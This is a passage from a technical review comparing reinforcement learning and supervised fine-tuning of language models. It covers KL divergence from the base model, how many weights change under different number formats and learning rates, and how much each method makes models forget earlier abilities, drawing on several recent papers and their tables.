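Suppose that trait A's base model asks "Shall I delete it?" 20% of the time, asks "Please confirm the deletion" 10% of the time, and deletes the file without asking the other 70%. Filtering out the deletions keeps the two questions in their original 2 to 1 ratio and gives a KL of 1.20 nats from the base model. The KL would be 1.61 nats for a model that always used the more common question, and 2.30 nats for one that always used the rarer question.

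Theorem 5.2 extends this from filtering to policy-gradient training. It treats training as two alternating stages:

1. Filter the current model's responses. By the lemma, this gives the closest distribution to the current model that always succeeds.
2. Adjust the weights to fit the filtered distribution as well as the model can.

Under certain conditions, repeating these stages leads to the policy with the smallest trained-to-base KL among the policies the model can represent that always succeed. With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy-gradient update is a gradient step on the second stage, for the same reason that a REINFORCE step is a shortened SFT step on the successful responses.

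The conditions are strict. The set of possible responses must be finite, and the model must be able to represent at least one policy that always succeeds. The representable policies must form an exponential family, which roughly means that the logarithm of each response's probability is linear in the adjustable parameters, apart from a normalising term. Each fit in the second stage must be exact, or the errors over the whole run must add up to a finite total.

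Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so training may not reach the closest solution. The proof also requires every representable policy to give every response some probability. Such a policy will sometimes fail if any response counts as a failure, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches. The condition on fitting matters even more in practice, because RL takes only one small step towards the filtered distribution before sampling again, rather than fitting it fully.

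### What small steps do

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* includes a theory of which valid strategies RL favours. In this theory, RL with a very small KL penalty preserves the base model's proportions among the strategies that training supports, while RL with no penalty collapses the policy onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty, so their theorem and experiments may not match exactly.

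The collapse happens because the model samples a common success more often than a rare one, so training reinforces the common one more often. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes it more likely. If the overall success rate is $J$, an average policy-gradient step raises the score of a successful response $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)(1-J)$. The more common question starts with twice the probability, so its score rises twice as fast and it becomes even more likely relative to the other question.

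The table shows how this applies to trait A's three responses, comparing RL with three kinds of SFT. Each run uses very small steps of plain gradient descent and stops when the model asks 90% of the time.

| Training | Commoner question | Rarer question | Trained-to-base KL | Base-to-trained KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible model | 60% | 30% | 0.79 nats | 1.03 nats |
| SFT on both questions, in the base model's proportions | 63% | 27% | 0.80 | 1.03 |
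| RL | 75% | 15% | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| SFT on the commoner question only | 86% | 4% | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| SFT on the rarer question only | 7% | 83% | 1.50 | 1.37 |

RL ends just above the KL floor, and the gap would grow if training continued. SFT can end closer to the floor than RL or much further from it, depending on the demonstrations. The sizes of these gaps are only illustrative, because a language model has countless possible wordings and uses the same weights for all of them.

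The same narrowing appears in real models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics, sampling 16 responses to each of 240 questions and sorting them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question, measured over equal numbers of responses, fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been too rare to appear in 16 samples, and a language model did the sorting, so this doesn't prove that RL created new strategies.

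### The theorem and the direction of KL

Theorem 5.2 is about trained-to-base KL. It can't hold in the same form for base-to-trained KL, because if the base model sometimes fails, that KL is infinite for every policy that never does. This is a limitation because base-to-trained KL was the better predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

The problem disappears if training stops at a success rate below 100%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that KL in either direction splits into a part from the change in success rate and a part from changes in wording. At any fixed success rate below 100%, the policy that keeps the base model's wording is therefore closest to the base model in both directions. Both directions also rank the five models in the table above in the same order.

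### When the advantage should disappear

RL has no advantage if only one response is acceptable. Every successful response is then the one SFT would demonstrate, so in the simple model above, RL follows the same path as SFT in shorter steps, and the two trained models are identical at any given success rate. A task that requires one exact software command and no explanation comes close to this case. Most traits are far from it, because a model can ask for confirmation or state its uncertainty in many ways.

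RL should also lose its advantage if the demonstrations resemble the model's own successful responses. In the three-response example, SFT on both questions in the base model's proportions ended slightly closer to the base model than RL did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It argues that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training prompts, while SFT strengthens only the strategies used in the demonstrations, so the outcome of SFT depends on the teacher.

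When traits are compared, the source of the demonstrations is therefore part of the treatment. If the laboratory gets trait A's demonstrations from a different model, trait A will probably seem to need more displacement than if the base model had written them and a grader had selected the ones in which the model asks first.

### How many weights change?

A model's outputs can change a lot while its weights change little, so changes in the weights need to be measured separately. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL range includes methods that learn from stored pairs of good and bad responses. For the four models trained with online RL, the range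 was 68.5% to 86.0%.

The changed weights were spread over almost every layer. The average change to a weight matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions. To test whether the other weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues froze them and repeated two training runs. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run.

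They concluded that the number of changed weights depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles the model's own output. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct responses, left about 91% of the weights unchanged. A preference-learning method left only about 7% unchanged when it trained on unfamiliar data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). The rejection-sampling result suggests that whether the model wrote the training data matters more than how recently it did so. However, these comparisons use models from different groups, and the learning rates and run lengths may also have differed.

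### Rounding hides small changes

Shenfeld and colleagues instead attributed the unchanged weights to rounding. Trainers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. When they repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, the models performed identically but the weight updates were no longer sparse.

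For example, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. An Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. At an RL learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a step is a fortieth of the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. At an SFT learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, two steps in the same direction are enough to reach the next number.

Many trainers keep a float32 master copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 only to run the model. Small changes then build up in the master copy, and after about 20 steps in the same direction, a weight near 0.02 can round to a new bfloat16 value. If the trainer stores only bfloat16 weights, rounding erases each small change immediately.

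Two 2026 papers on sending weights between computers more efficiently measured the effect step by step. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model with GRPO and recorded how many weights changed at each synchronisation between the trainer and the machines that generate rollouts.

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| float32 master copy | 99.46% |
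| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training, so a researcher could report that RL changes nearly every weight or hardly any, depending on which copy of the weights they examine.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, traced the sparse updates to rounding in bfloat16, where a single change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its value. From the sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone, they predicted that 95% to 98% of the changes in one step would be lost to rounding, close to the 99% they observed. Sparse gradients weren't the cause, because about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. Fresh data isn't necessary for sparse updates either, since over 98.5%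 of the weights still stayed the same at each step when they reused rollouts for up to 32 steps.

### Is it the method or the learning rate?

Rounding can hide small changes, but it doesn't explain why RL's changes would be smaller. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested whether on-policy data makes the changes smaller when the learning rate is the same. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student wrote the responses in one condition, and the teacher wrote them in the other. Everything else, including the loss, could stay the same, which isn't possible when comparing RL with SFT.

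At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, between 85% and 90% of the weights stayed within a millionth of their starting values, compared with only 52% to 60% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Whether the responses came from the teacher or the student had a much smaller effect, and in every matched comparison the teacher's responses produced updates at least as sparse as the student's own. This is the best evidence so far that the learning rate, not on-policy data, determines how many weights visibly change.

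Piskorz and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the finding about outputs, because they counted changed weights, while the four-objective experiment measured KL. Their teacher also came from the same model family as the student and supplied a full set of probabilities at every token, so its text was probably closer to the student's own than GPT-4o's answers were to Qwen's.

Other results still suggest that on-policy data moves the weights less. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also studied student models that write their own responses and learn from a teacher's probabilities. Their weights moved by 0.049% of their overall size, while SFT on fixed data with the same base model and prompts moved them by 0.83%, about 17 times as much. The methods ranked in the same order by sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, under several definitions of "unchanged". But the result of Piskorz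 and colleagues is a reason to check the learning rates before attributing the difference to the data. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* also describes an RL-trained model with unusually large and dense changes, so RL doesn't guarantee small ones.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes updates look sparse but argue that it doesn't fully explain the sparsity. They first corrected the count of unchanged weights by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. For weights near 0.001, bfloat16 can represent smaller differences than that. With a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

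Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the visible changes tended to fall on the same weights in five RL runs that started from one base model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between two runs (the number of weights changed in both, divided by the number changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They infer that the shape of the pretrained model steers RL towards certain weights. But part of the overlap may have a simpler cause. Small weights need smaller changes to reach a new bfloat16 value, and all five runs started with the same small weights.

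### Weight distance as a unit

The distance between a model's weights before and after training would be a poor common unit for SFT and RL, even though it is easy to measure. The number of weights that changed would be a worse unit.

The optimizer alone can change the number of weights that RL alters by a factor of a thousand. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by RL with two optimizers. AdamW, a common version of Adam, changed about 10% of the weights, while plain stochastic gradient descent changed about 0.01%. The number of changed weights therefore can't measure how much RL a model received.

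Measuring how far the weights move avoids the rounding threshold, but the result still depends on the learning rate. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found weight changes over 200 times larger after SFT than after RL, but SFT usually uses a higher learning rate, which could explain much of that ratio.

The distance a model moves also differs from the amount of training it receives. After 100 equal steps, a weight is 100 steps from its starting value if every step went in the same direction, typically about 10 steps away if each went up or down at random, and back where it started if 50 went up and 50 went down.

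Distance also has several definitions, which can give different comparisons of the same two runs. Suppose one run changes a single weight by 1, and another changes 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The usual straight-line distance is 1 for both. Adding up the absolute changes gives 1 for the first run and 100 for the second, and counting the changed weights gives 1 and 10,000.

Even with an agreed definition, equal distances can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights are 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 moves the weights a distance of about 9 but leaves the output the same, because their product is still 1. Changing one of them to 1.1 moves the weights by 0.1 but raises the output by 10%. Real networks contain matrices that combine in a similar way, so a large change in the weights can have no effect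 while a small one alters every response.

Adapters also make weight distance ambiguous. In TinyLoRA, 13 trained numbers control changes to many weight matrices, so the distance depends on whether a researcher measures those 13 numbers or the full matrices. Measuring the full matrices allows a comparison with ordinary training, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight distance predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

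## Does reinforcement learning forget less, and does KL divergence explain it?

Forgetting is the drop in a model's performance on tasks other than the one it trained on. In most direct comparisons, RL causes less forgetting than SFT for a similar gain on the new task. But the difference depends heavily on the SFT hyperparameters, and in some experiments a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size nearly eliminate it. KL divergence from the base model predicts forgetting well across runs in one small, controlled setting, but poorly across different tasks and models.

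### Trade-off curves

A trainer can always reduce forgetting by teaching the model less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run proves little. In RL's Razor, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore measured dozens of models on both their accuracy on the new task and their performance on earlier abilities. These earlier abilities were common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming for the language models, and opening and closing drawers for the robot model.

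For each method, they found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one score without doing worse on the other. They kept the models within 2 points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them. The curves give a response-matched comparison, because they show how much each method had forgotten at any given accuracy on the new task.

The curve was nearly flat for RL, so models learned the new task with little loss elsewhere. It sloped downwards for SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities. In science and tool use, SFT models kept some of their earlier abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, then lost them quickly as that accuracy rose further. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the science questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger models started with better scores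 but showed the same trade-off.

### Points lost per point gained

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four open models and three tasks: following instructions (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. They generated the SFT demonstrations with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

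The table shows their results for the two larger models. "Other tasks" is the average change on the tasks the model didn't train on, and the ratio is the points lost on those tasks for each point gained on the new task.

| Model and new task | SFT: new task / other tasks | Lost per point gained | GRPO: new task / other tasks | Lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | 1.10 | +18.4 / −3.4 | 0.18 |
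| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | 3.47 | +14.6 / +0.2 | no loss |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | 1.43 | +60.4 / +0.5 | no loss |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | 0.23 | +17.0 / −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | 1.55 | +8.4 / −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | 2.81 | +29.2 / +0.3 | no loss |

On instruction following, the models learned more from SFT than from GRPO, which could explain some of SFT's extra forgetting. Dividing forgetting by the gain only partly corrects for this, because the trade-off curves suggest that forgetting speeds up as accuracy rises. But extra learning can't explain SFT's extra forgetting in the other four rows, where GRPO forgot almost nothing and gained either more than SFT or only a point less.

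SFT also made the model worse at answering open-ended requests, which AlpacaEval tests. A judge preferred the original Llama model's answer to GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT, the rate fell to 23.5% for the model trained on instructions, 11.6% for the one trained on general knowledge and zero for the one trained on Countdown. After RL on the same tasks, it stayed between 41% and 43%.

### Which part of RL protects the model?

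Unlike SFT, GRPO uses on-policy data, weights responses by their advantages and often includes a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which weights each response by its reward instead of its advantage. The models usually learned less with REINFORCE, but it caused no forgetting on general knowledge and Countdown. They concluded that on-policy data is the main cause of RL's better retention.

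Lai and colleagues had proposed a different cause in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). Chen and colleagues say the paper credits a form of regularisation built into the advantage estimate, but the REINFORCE result counts against that explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues say it credits RL's use of negative examples. The 1–0 Reinforce result counts against that explanation, because the method ignores failures but still forgot little on the science questions.

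The evidence is weaker on instruction following. Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE, more than twice the 3.4 it lost with GRPO, for a slightly smaller gain. Qwen gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9, or 0.51 points lost per point gained, worse than SFT's 0.23. Since the KL penalty also made a difference for Llama on this task, on-policy data may not be the whole explanation when the new task, like many traits, affects how a model responds to nearly every prompt.

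### SFT with gentler settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its training settings. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, the model scored 67.35% on the new task, and its average on six earlier abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, it scored 66.32% on the new task and averaged 63.54% on the earlier abilities.

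The gentler run therefore scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. A trainer who compared only scores on the new task would choose the harsher settings because of that one question.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. For SFT, they used the learning rates in the released code, then tried gentler settings.

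| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On the 8-billion-weight model, SFT with gentler settings retained earlier abilities as well as GRPO did. It also learned as much on general knowledge, but GRPO gained about 3 points more on instruction following. On the 1-billion-weight model, GRPO still forgot less, though gentler SFT settings removed most of the gap. Joshi and colleagues searched for better settings only for SFT and ran GRPO with one configuration per task, so a better-tuned GRPO might outperform SFT again.

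*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that Joshi and colleagues cite, also found that a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting of general abilities while keeping performance on the new task about the same.

These results matter for measuring dose because the harsh and gentle SFT runs used the same demonstrations for two epochs each, so they had the same number of examples and tokens and essentially the same compute. The gentle runs even took more gradient steps, since their batches were smaller.

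Multiplying steps by learning rate doesn't distinguish the gentle runs from the harsh ones either. In three of the four comparisons, the gentle run's product was 1.6 times the harsh run's, and in the fourth (the 8-billion-weight model on instructions) it was 0.4 times. So a run can get more training by this measure and still forget over 30 points less. A few large steps seem to cause more forgetting than many small ones, even if the small ones could in principle move the weights further.

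On science questions, training for three epochs instead of two at a low learning rate improved the new-task score slightly, but the model still didn't match the best two-epoch runs at higher rates. A low learning rate may therefore limit how well the model learns the new task, at least with that amount of data.

### Is on-policy data still better after tuning?

Joshi and colleagues' main experiment compares SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from demonstrations instead of rewards. Shenfeld and a different group of colleagues introduced SDFT in 2026.

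1. The model being trained writes its own response to a prompt.
2. A teacher reads the same prompt with the demonstration attached. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model.
3. At each position in the model's response, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The experiment therefore tests the effect of on-policy data, and is weaker evidence about RL with a reward. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and 42 configurations for SDFT, which has an extra setting. For each method, they picked the configuration with the highest sum of new-task gain and retained ability. The retention suite now covered nine abilities, including mathematics and safety.

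| New task | SFT: gain / drop | SDFT: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT performed about equally on science and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much as SFT. Its lead grew when Joshi and colleagues allowed each method to lose no more than 3 points of earlier ability, with SDFT gaining 18.5 points and SFT 7.3. After bar-exam training, mathematics scores fell by about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT, but instruction-following scores fell by about 23 points with both.

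SDFT's forgetting also grew more slowly as the learning rate rose, so a poorly chosen learning rate did less harm. But SDFT needed tuning too. On the bar exam, choosing its settings by new-task score alone raised that score by 0.1 points and lowered earlier ability by another 3.1 points. SDFT also takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT.

Measured forgetting depends on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks where the model writes out an answer, but by only 3 to 8 on tasks with fixed answer options. Some of what looks like lost knowledge may be a lost ability to produce a usable answer. The larger effect would probably appear in a study of traits, because the grades are based on the model's free responses.

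### How far do the papers conflict?

The three papers searched very different ranges of settings.

| Paper | Models | SFT learning rates | SFT batch sizes | RL learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3B (SFT on science also at 7B and 14B) | $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 to 128 | $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | 1B to 8B | one default per model size | 64 or 128 | one default per model size |
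| Joshi and colleagues, main experiment | 7B and 14B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 16 to 64 | no RL |

The conflict with Chen and colleagues is mostly due to settings. Their appendix lists a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the larger models without specifying the method, but their released script uses $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT on Llama 3.1 8B. Reruns by Joshi and colleagues suggest that the original SFT runs used the script's rate. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, instruction following dropped by 25.9 points, close to the original 27.8, whereas at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with smaller batches it dropped by 1.6. Joshi and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for GRPO. If Chen and colleagues did too, their learning rate was ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO.

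Differences in training settings don't explain the conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues well, because they tried a wide range of settings and plotted the whole trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. They included a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 16, which Joshi and colleagues found best for SFT on science. Both groups drew their science questions from the same chemistry dataset and tested models with 7 and 14 billion weights. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues report that high accuracy required substantial forgetting at every model size, while Joshi and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model improved from 34% to 69% accuracy with 1.4 points of forgetting.

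Both findings could still fit a pattern in which SFT forgets faster as it nears its highest accuracy on the new task. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, SFT's last 2.2-point gain in science accuracy came with a further 7.1-point loss in earlier ability, and Shenfeld and colleagues also found that losses accelerated. The two findings may differ only in where the acceleration begins, which could depend on who wrote the demonstrations and how the researchers scored the tests.

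The comparisons suggest that SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, and that losses of 20 or 30 points probably reflect poor training settings. RL and other on-policy methods still tend to keep more of a model's earlier abilities, especially in small models, on some harder tasks, and when nobody has tuned the settings for retention. Joshi and colleagues don't report any RL runs that test whether well-tuned SFT can match RL on the RL's Razor tasks.

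### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose an "empirical forgetting law" in which the amount a model forgets depends on its base-to-trained KL on prompts from the new task, regardless of the training method. If this holds, trainers could estimate the damage to a model's earlier abilities without testing them.

Most of the evidence comes from their digit-parity task. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using 500 images of each. They then trained it further on digit parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They did about 500 runs per method, and when forgetting was plotted against KL, the results for RL and for SFT with different labels fell on one curve. A quadratic in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). In their language models, the same kind of fit gave an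 $R^2$ of 0.71, and they attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

They also tested other measures of displacement on the digit task.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Base-to-trained KL | 0.96 |
| Trained-to-base KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in output probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
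| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well. Measures of weight change did much worse, even the one that counted changes more heavily in the parameters the old task relied on. In language models, Joshi and colleagues also tracked several measures of weight change during training, hoping for an early warning of severe forgetting. They found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

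A correlation alone can't show that KL matters, since a long or aggressive run would raise both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore computed the distribution of correct labels closest to the base network's output for each digit image, and drew SFT labels from it. In the earlier example, this "oracle" would label a picture of a 4 with each of the five even digits equally often. A network trained with SFT on these labels forgot less than one trained with RL.

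They also ran SFT on responses from an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on responses collected throughout a GRPO run, it learned slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more. So SFT on the right demonstrations can forget little, even without any rewards in training.

The results from gentler settings contradict the idea that a model must train on its own responses to avoid forgetting. They are still compatible with the forgetting law, because a lower learning rate may have kept the models closer to the base model in KL. Joshi and colleagues' list of warning signs covers weight changes and the training loss but not KL, so whether this happened remains an open question.

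### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues measured base-to-trained KL in their two smallest models and found a much weaker relationship. Besides SFT and GRPO, they included Self-SFT, which trains a model on correct responses that it generated before training. Each cell below gives the KL, then the drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
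| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

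GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. But across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which means a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Using ranks instead of raw values gives a correlation of 0.54, so a curved relationship alone doesn't explain the weak fit.

KL values from different tasks aren't comparable. GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 nats on Countdown without any forgetting, while Self-SFT moved Qwen by 3.0 nats on general knowledge and Qwen lost 14 points. Longer answers can also raise KL on their own. A laboratory therefore couldn't set one KL limit for traits A and B and expect it to protect the model equally in both runs.

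The law also poorly predicts which of two SFT runs on the same task will forget more. In each row, the Self-SFT or SFT run with the higher KL should have forgotten more, but this is true in only two of the six rows. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 prompts, but these results suggest that KL distinguishes RL from SFT better than it distinguishes one SFT run from another.

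In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct exception. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that the RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the base model. They looked for an explanation in the model's circuits, the sets of internal components that produce a behaviour. In the base model, the circuit for the science task included 297 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. About 68% of those heads remained in the circuit after RL, compared with 52% after SFT.

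This isn't a clean test of the forgetting law, because the RL run started from the SFT model instead of the base model. The RL model had both kinds of training, which could explain its larger KL. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured KL on the tasks used to test retention, whereas the law concerns KL on prompts from the new task. They report that RL's KL was larger but don't give the values, and they studied only one model and one task. The result doesn't refute the law, but it is a reason to measure circuits or abilities directly.

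### Why would learning one task damage another?

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a large KL divergence on the new task damages other abilities. Several groups have tried to explain forgetting with simplified models.

Chen and colleagues represented a model's behaviour as a distribution made of two bell curves, one for what the model already knows and one for what it is learning. SFT trained on samples from the desired new curve, while RL trained on the model's own samples. When the model had only one curve, SFT forgot slightly less than RL. When it had separate curves for old and new behaviour, RL moved the new curve into place and left the old one nearly unchanged, whereas SFT moved probability away from the old curve.

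Learning rates complicate this comparison as well. In the simulation with two curves, SFT learned the new behaviour only at a learning rate 15 times RL's. At RL's rate, SFT forgot little but hadn't learned the new behaviour when the simulation stopped. RL also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. In the simplest case, old and new behaviours never overlap, and the model already represents both perfectly. It only has to learn how often to use each one. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability it gives to old behaviour and $\alpha$ the share it ought to give. The two losses are

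$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\ln(1-\beta) \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = \beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The SFT loss is the KL divergence from the new data to the model. The model gives each new response $1-\beta$ times its probability in the data, so the loss falls as $\beta$ falls and is lowest when $\beta$ is zero and the model has completely abandoned its old behaviour. The RL loss is lowest when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and $\beta$ starts at 0.75, the RL loss is already zero and RL changes nothing, but the SFT loss is 1.39 and SFT lowers it by removing old behaviour.

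The result follows largely from the choice of targets. In this model, the RL target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour, as it would with a KL penalty, while the SFT target is based only on new data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data is old behaviour, SFT keeps exactly that share. Because the theorem builds old behaviour into the RL target, it can't explain why RL without a KL penalty also forgot little in the experiments. The model also has no prompts, so making new behaviour more likely makes old behaviour less likely. In a language model, old and new behaviours mostly occur in response to different prompts, and training on one set of prompts has to cause forgetting on the other through the shared weights.

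*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way it could spread. In the paper's model, every question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer can take several forms, such as "no" and "nope". Each form's score is the sum of an answer score and a style score, both of which depend on the prompt. The model gives the form with the highest total.

Suppose the right answer to an old question is "yes", which has an answer score of 1, while "no" and "nope" have 0. The model then goes through SFT on a new task, with a teacher who is always right but strongly prefers "nope" to "no". If the old prompt resembles the new ones, this training might add a style score of 1.5 to "nope" on the old prompt and 0.2 to "yes". The totals are then 1.5 for "nope" and 1.2 for "yes", so the model gets the old question wrong even though the answer scores haven't changed.

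RL rewards "no" and "nope" equally. Liang and colleagues prove that if the model starts with no preference between forms and follows the exact gradient, RL never creates a preference, so it doesn't cause this kind of forgetting. Real models start with strong preferences, and RL on sampled responses tends to reinforce the more common forms, so RL is unlikely to prevent this forgetting completely. But the theory fits the finding that SFT on a different model's responses is riskier than SFT on responses close to the model's own.

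The paper also proves that both methods change the answer scores in the same direction. As with REINFORCE, the RL step is a shortened SFT step, so the methods differ only in step length and in how they treat style.

### The puzzle of Self-SFT

Self-SFT tests whether a model forgets less when it trains on demonstrations it wrote itself, even if they are never refreshed. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, more than with SFT on a larger model's answers. It lost this much even though Self-SFT seems ideal in theory. Self-SFT imitates the filtered distribution from Lemma 5.1, which is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always succeed.

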